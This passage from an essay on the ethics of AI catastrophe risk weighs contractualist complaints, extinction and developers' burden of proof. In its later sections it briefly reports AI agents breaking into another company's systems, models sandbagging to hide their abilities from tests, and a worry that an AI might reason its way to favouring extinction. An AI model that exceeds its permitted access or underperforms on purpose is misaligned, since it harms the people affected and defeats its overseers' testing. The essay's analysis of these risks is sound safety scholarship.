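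| Ex ante, if everyone exposed would die | 1 in 20,000 chance of death | 1 in 20,000 chance of death |
| Ex post, weighted by the chance that there are victims | 1 in 20,000 chance of death | 1 in 20,000 chance of death |
| Ex post, unweighted | A whole life | A whole life |

The unweighted measure would require the safeguard in both variants, but it would also forbid air travel, because a crash might kill someone on the ground, so it has the same problem of forbidding every risk. The weighted ex post measure avoids this problem but does not distinguish between 100,000 deaths and 10 million.

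The ex ante measure has a different weakness if the victims could be anyone. At a VSL of $10 million, the safeguard is worth about 0.6 cents to each person in variant A and about 60 cents in variant B. If all 8 billion people shared the cost, each would pay 25 cents, and the result would match the cost-benefit test. But if the cost falls on a million shareholders, who lose $2,000 each, each shareholder's complaint against paying for the safeguard is far larger than anyone's complaint against going without it. Ex ante contractualism would then let the developer leave the safeguard out in variant B, even though it would prevent 500 expected deaths.

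A contractualist could answer that shareholders have no claim to profits made by endangering people. But this answer assumes that the release without the safeguard is wrong, which the comparison of complaints was supposed to show.

Extinction removes the uncertainty about who the victims would be. If a release has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person has a 1% chance of death, and the ex ante and weighted ex post measures give the same result. Each person therefore has a serious complaint, worth $100,000 on Jones's figures. The developer owes them an answer even if losses can't be added across people.

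Small reductions in the risk of extinction look much less important to a contractualist who refuses to add up different people's complaints. Suppose that a government can spend $1 billion either on research that lowers the risk by one in a million or on treatment for 100 patients who will otherwise die. The research would save 8,000 lives in expectation, so a cost-benefit analysis strongly favors it. But each patient has far more at stake than anyone the research would protect, so the contractualist should pay for the treatment. The difference in stakes shrinks if the patients have not yet been identified, because each potential patient would then have only a slight chance of needing the treatment.

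### Can expected gains answer the complaint?

A developer might reply that AI will give each person more than it puts at risk. Ex ante contractualism allows this reply because it bases a person's complaint on her prospects as a whole. Someone with 40 years left to live loses about five months of life expectancy from a 1% risk of immediate death, so a treatment that adds more than five months to her life if she survives would make up for it. If the risk is 10%, the treatment would have to add about four and a half years. Bostrom estimates far larger possible gains, which would offset even very high risks.

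However, as in Hansson's test of a fair exchange, the gain has to reach each person who bears the risk. A woman who will never be able to afford the treatment still has a complaint about her 1% risk, even if a billion others live to 150.

She can also compare the release with a safer way of getting the same benefits. Suppose another year of testing would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%. Releasing the system now would then add half a percentage point to each person's chance of death, and most people would still get the benefits if they waited a year. That seems a good reason to reject a principle permitting immediate release.

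But the patients who will die during the year have a stronger complaint against waiting, because each of them stands to lose almost her whole remaining life. If complaints don't add up, even one patient's complaint outweighs those of billions of people who each face an extra 1 in 200 chance of death. On this view, the developer should release the system immediately, although waiting would avoid 40 million expected deaths, which makes contractualism much less cautious than cost-benefit analysis.

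Some philosophers avoid this result by allowing different people's losses to be added together only in some cases. Lazar, building on work by Alex Voorhoeve, suggests a test based on duties of rescue. One person's smaller loss doesn't count against another's larger loss if she would have a duty to bear it to save the other person. Everyone has a duty to bear a headache to save a life, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. But people have no duty to give up their legs to save a stranger, so the loss of enough legs can outweigh a death.

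Few people think anyone has a duty to run a 1 in 200 risk of death to save a stranger. If there is no such duty, the billions of complaints count together, and the developer should wait. A risk of 6 in 10 billion, as in variant A, is so slight that anyone would have a duty to accept it to save a life, so complaints about it don't count, however many people have them. Unlike a bare threshold, the test gives a reason for ignoring some small risks and not others. Its boundary is still vague, because people disagree about how much danger a rescuer must face.

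Many deontologists would add that causing harm is worse than allowing it. This favours waiting, because a developer that waits allows an illness to kill the patients, whereas a developer that releases a system that fails has itself killed everyone. The distinction applies less clearly to a government, which would be preventing a company from offering a cure.

### People who would never be born

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Longtermists think this is the worst thing about extinction, but a theory based on claims has trouble explaining why, because every claim must belong to someone. A person who will be born in 2100 can have a claim against a developer that leaves behind a hidden danger. If humanity dies out first, she never exists, so nobody has wronged her.

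D'Alessandro reports that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) found no obvious objection, on Scanlon's view, to extinction that people chose. An AI catastrophe would be involuntary and would wrong the 8 billion people it killed, but on this view the absence of later generations would not wrong anyone else. An accident that killed 99% of humanity would therefore be nearly as wrong as one that killed everyone, even if the survivors could rebuild civilisation.

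In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Frick argues that humanity itself has value and that the right response to that value is to try to sustain it. This explains why extinction would be a special kind of loss without claiming that possible people have a right to be born. But the resulting reason for caution isn't a duty owed to anyone in particular, so no one could waive it or demand compensation if it were ignored.

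Some deontological views go further and imply that extinction could be desirable. D'Alessandro describes one argument that starts from the common belief that avoiding harm matters much more than providing benefits. Having a child causes someone to experience both suffering and pleasure. If harms count for much more, having a child is permissible only when the expected good in the child's life far exceeds the expected bad. Ordinary lives may not meet that standard, in which case people should stop having children. Giving less priority to avoiding harm blocks this conclusion but brings the theory closer to consequentialism.

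According to another family of views, numbers don't matter at all. In one version, someone who must choose between saving a larger group and a smaller one should hold a lottery weighted by the number of people in each. D'Alessandro notes that if the choice were between losing half of humanity and losing all of it, this lottery would leave a 1 in 3 chance of extinction.

He thinks most people would revise one of these theories if it led them to welcome extinction, but he worries that an AI system might follow it to that conclusion. The arguments about having children matter much less for a developer's own obligations, because they concern people who would never exist and don't permit killing anyone who does. Deontologists can disagree about whether a childless future would be a tragedy and still agree that an AI accident would violate the rights of everyone alive.

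### The duty to investigate

These theories can compare risks only if someone can estimate those risks. Aaronson's 2% limit would permit AI development on the superforecasters' median estimate from the 2022 forecasting tournament, which is below 2%, but forbid it on the specialists' median estimate, which is above 2%.

Martin Smith proposes defining risk by normalcy instead of probability. On his view, a harm is a serious risk if it could happen without anything abnormal taking place, and an event is abnormal, roughly, if it would call for a special explanation. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, it is hard to say that an AI system exceeding its instructions is abnormal, even though nobody knows how often this will happen. But if an accident would be equally abnormal for each of 35 releases, the series is no riskier than a single release on this view. Smith's definition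 therefore avoids the skier paradox but ignores how risk accumulates, which is one of the main dangers of repeated releases.

A more natural response is that a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its system is should find out. This duty is surprisingly hard to derive from a duty not to kill. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) reports that Holly Smith has argued that deontologists can't, on their own principles, require people to gather information before acting. A developer that skips its tests and happens to release a safe system hasn't killed anyone. Testing would have made a breach less likely, but deontology doesn't generally require people to maximise the chance that they fulfil their duties.

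Lee-Stronach thinks decision theory can fill the gap, because information has value when it could change what a person ought to do. Suppose a developer thinks its system is equally likely to carry a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a million risk of catastrophe, and the law allows at most 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 200, so the developer may not release the system. A test that told the two cases apart would give the developer an even chance of being allowed to release it, and would stop the developer from exposing people to the larger risk.

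Contractualism more directly supports the duty to investigate. Anyone exposed to a possible catastrophe could reasonably reject a principle that lets developers release systems without looking for the danger, since looking usually burdens developers much less than the catastrophe would harm that person. Developers therefore owe each exposed person an investigation, and wrong that person by skipping it even if the system turns out to be harmless.

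### Can developers meet the burden of proof?

Investigation may not settle whether an AI system would be dangerous, and a rule must then assign the burden of proof. Häggström proposes placing it on developers. This fits a duty-based view well, because developers want to change other people's situation, and those people have no obligation to prove that the change would be dangerous.

For ordinary failures, developers can often meet this burden. If a system passes all *n* independent, realistic tests, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, and below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Developers can run millions of tests on an AI system cheaply.

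The same method can't establish that a catastrophe is unlikely, because testing has the gaps Häggström identifies. Users kept discovering new abilities in advanced models for many months after release. Developers also can't trust the tests until they know that the system isn't concealing its abilities, which makes the procedure largely circular. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework listed "sandbagging", in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is, among the abilities the company was still looking for ways to test.

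Other industries support claims about very rare accidents without waiting for them to happen. Aircraft engineers must show that certain catastrophic failures will occur less than once in a billion flight hours, partly by combining the known failure rates of separate parts. This method can't yet be used for large AI models because nobody can divide them into parts with known failure rates.

A developer can meet the burden of proof for a system that clearly lacks the ability to cause a disaster, such as a program that only sorts photographs. For a more capable system, the developer could try to show that outside controls would contain any failure, but the July 2026 break-in came from agents that OpenAI was already testing. A law requiring proof that the risk of catastrophe was below one in a million would probably stop the most advanced systems without affecting most other AI.

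People who need those systems could object that they are harmed by a standard nobody can meet. A contractualist might therefore ask for less than proof. The developer would have to make every check that the people at risk could reasonably demand, and show that waiting would not soon produce better evidence. A developer could meet the first condition with present methods. The second is harder while researchers are still learning to detect sandbagging, because another year of research could reveal whether the tests already done can be trusted.
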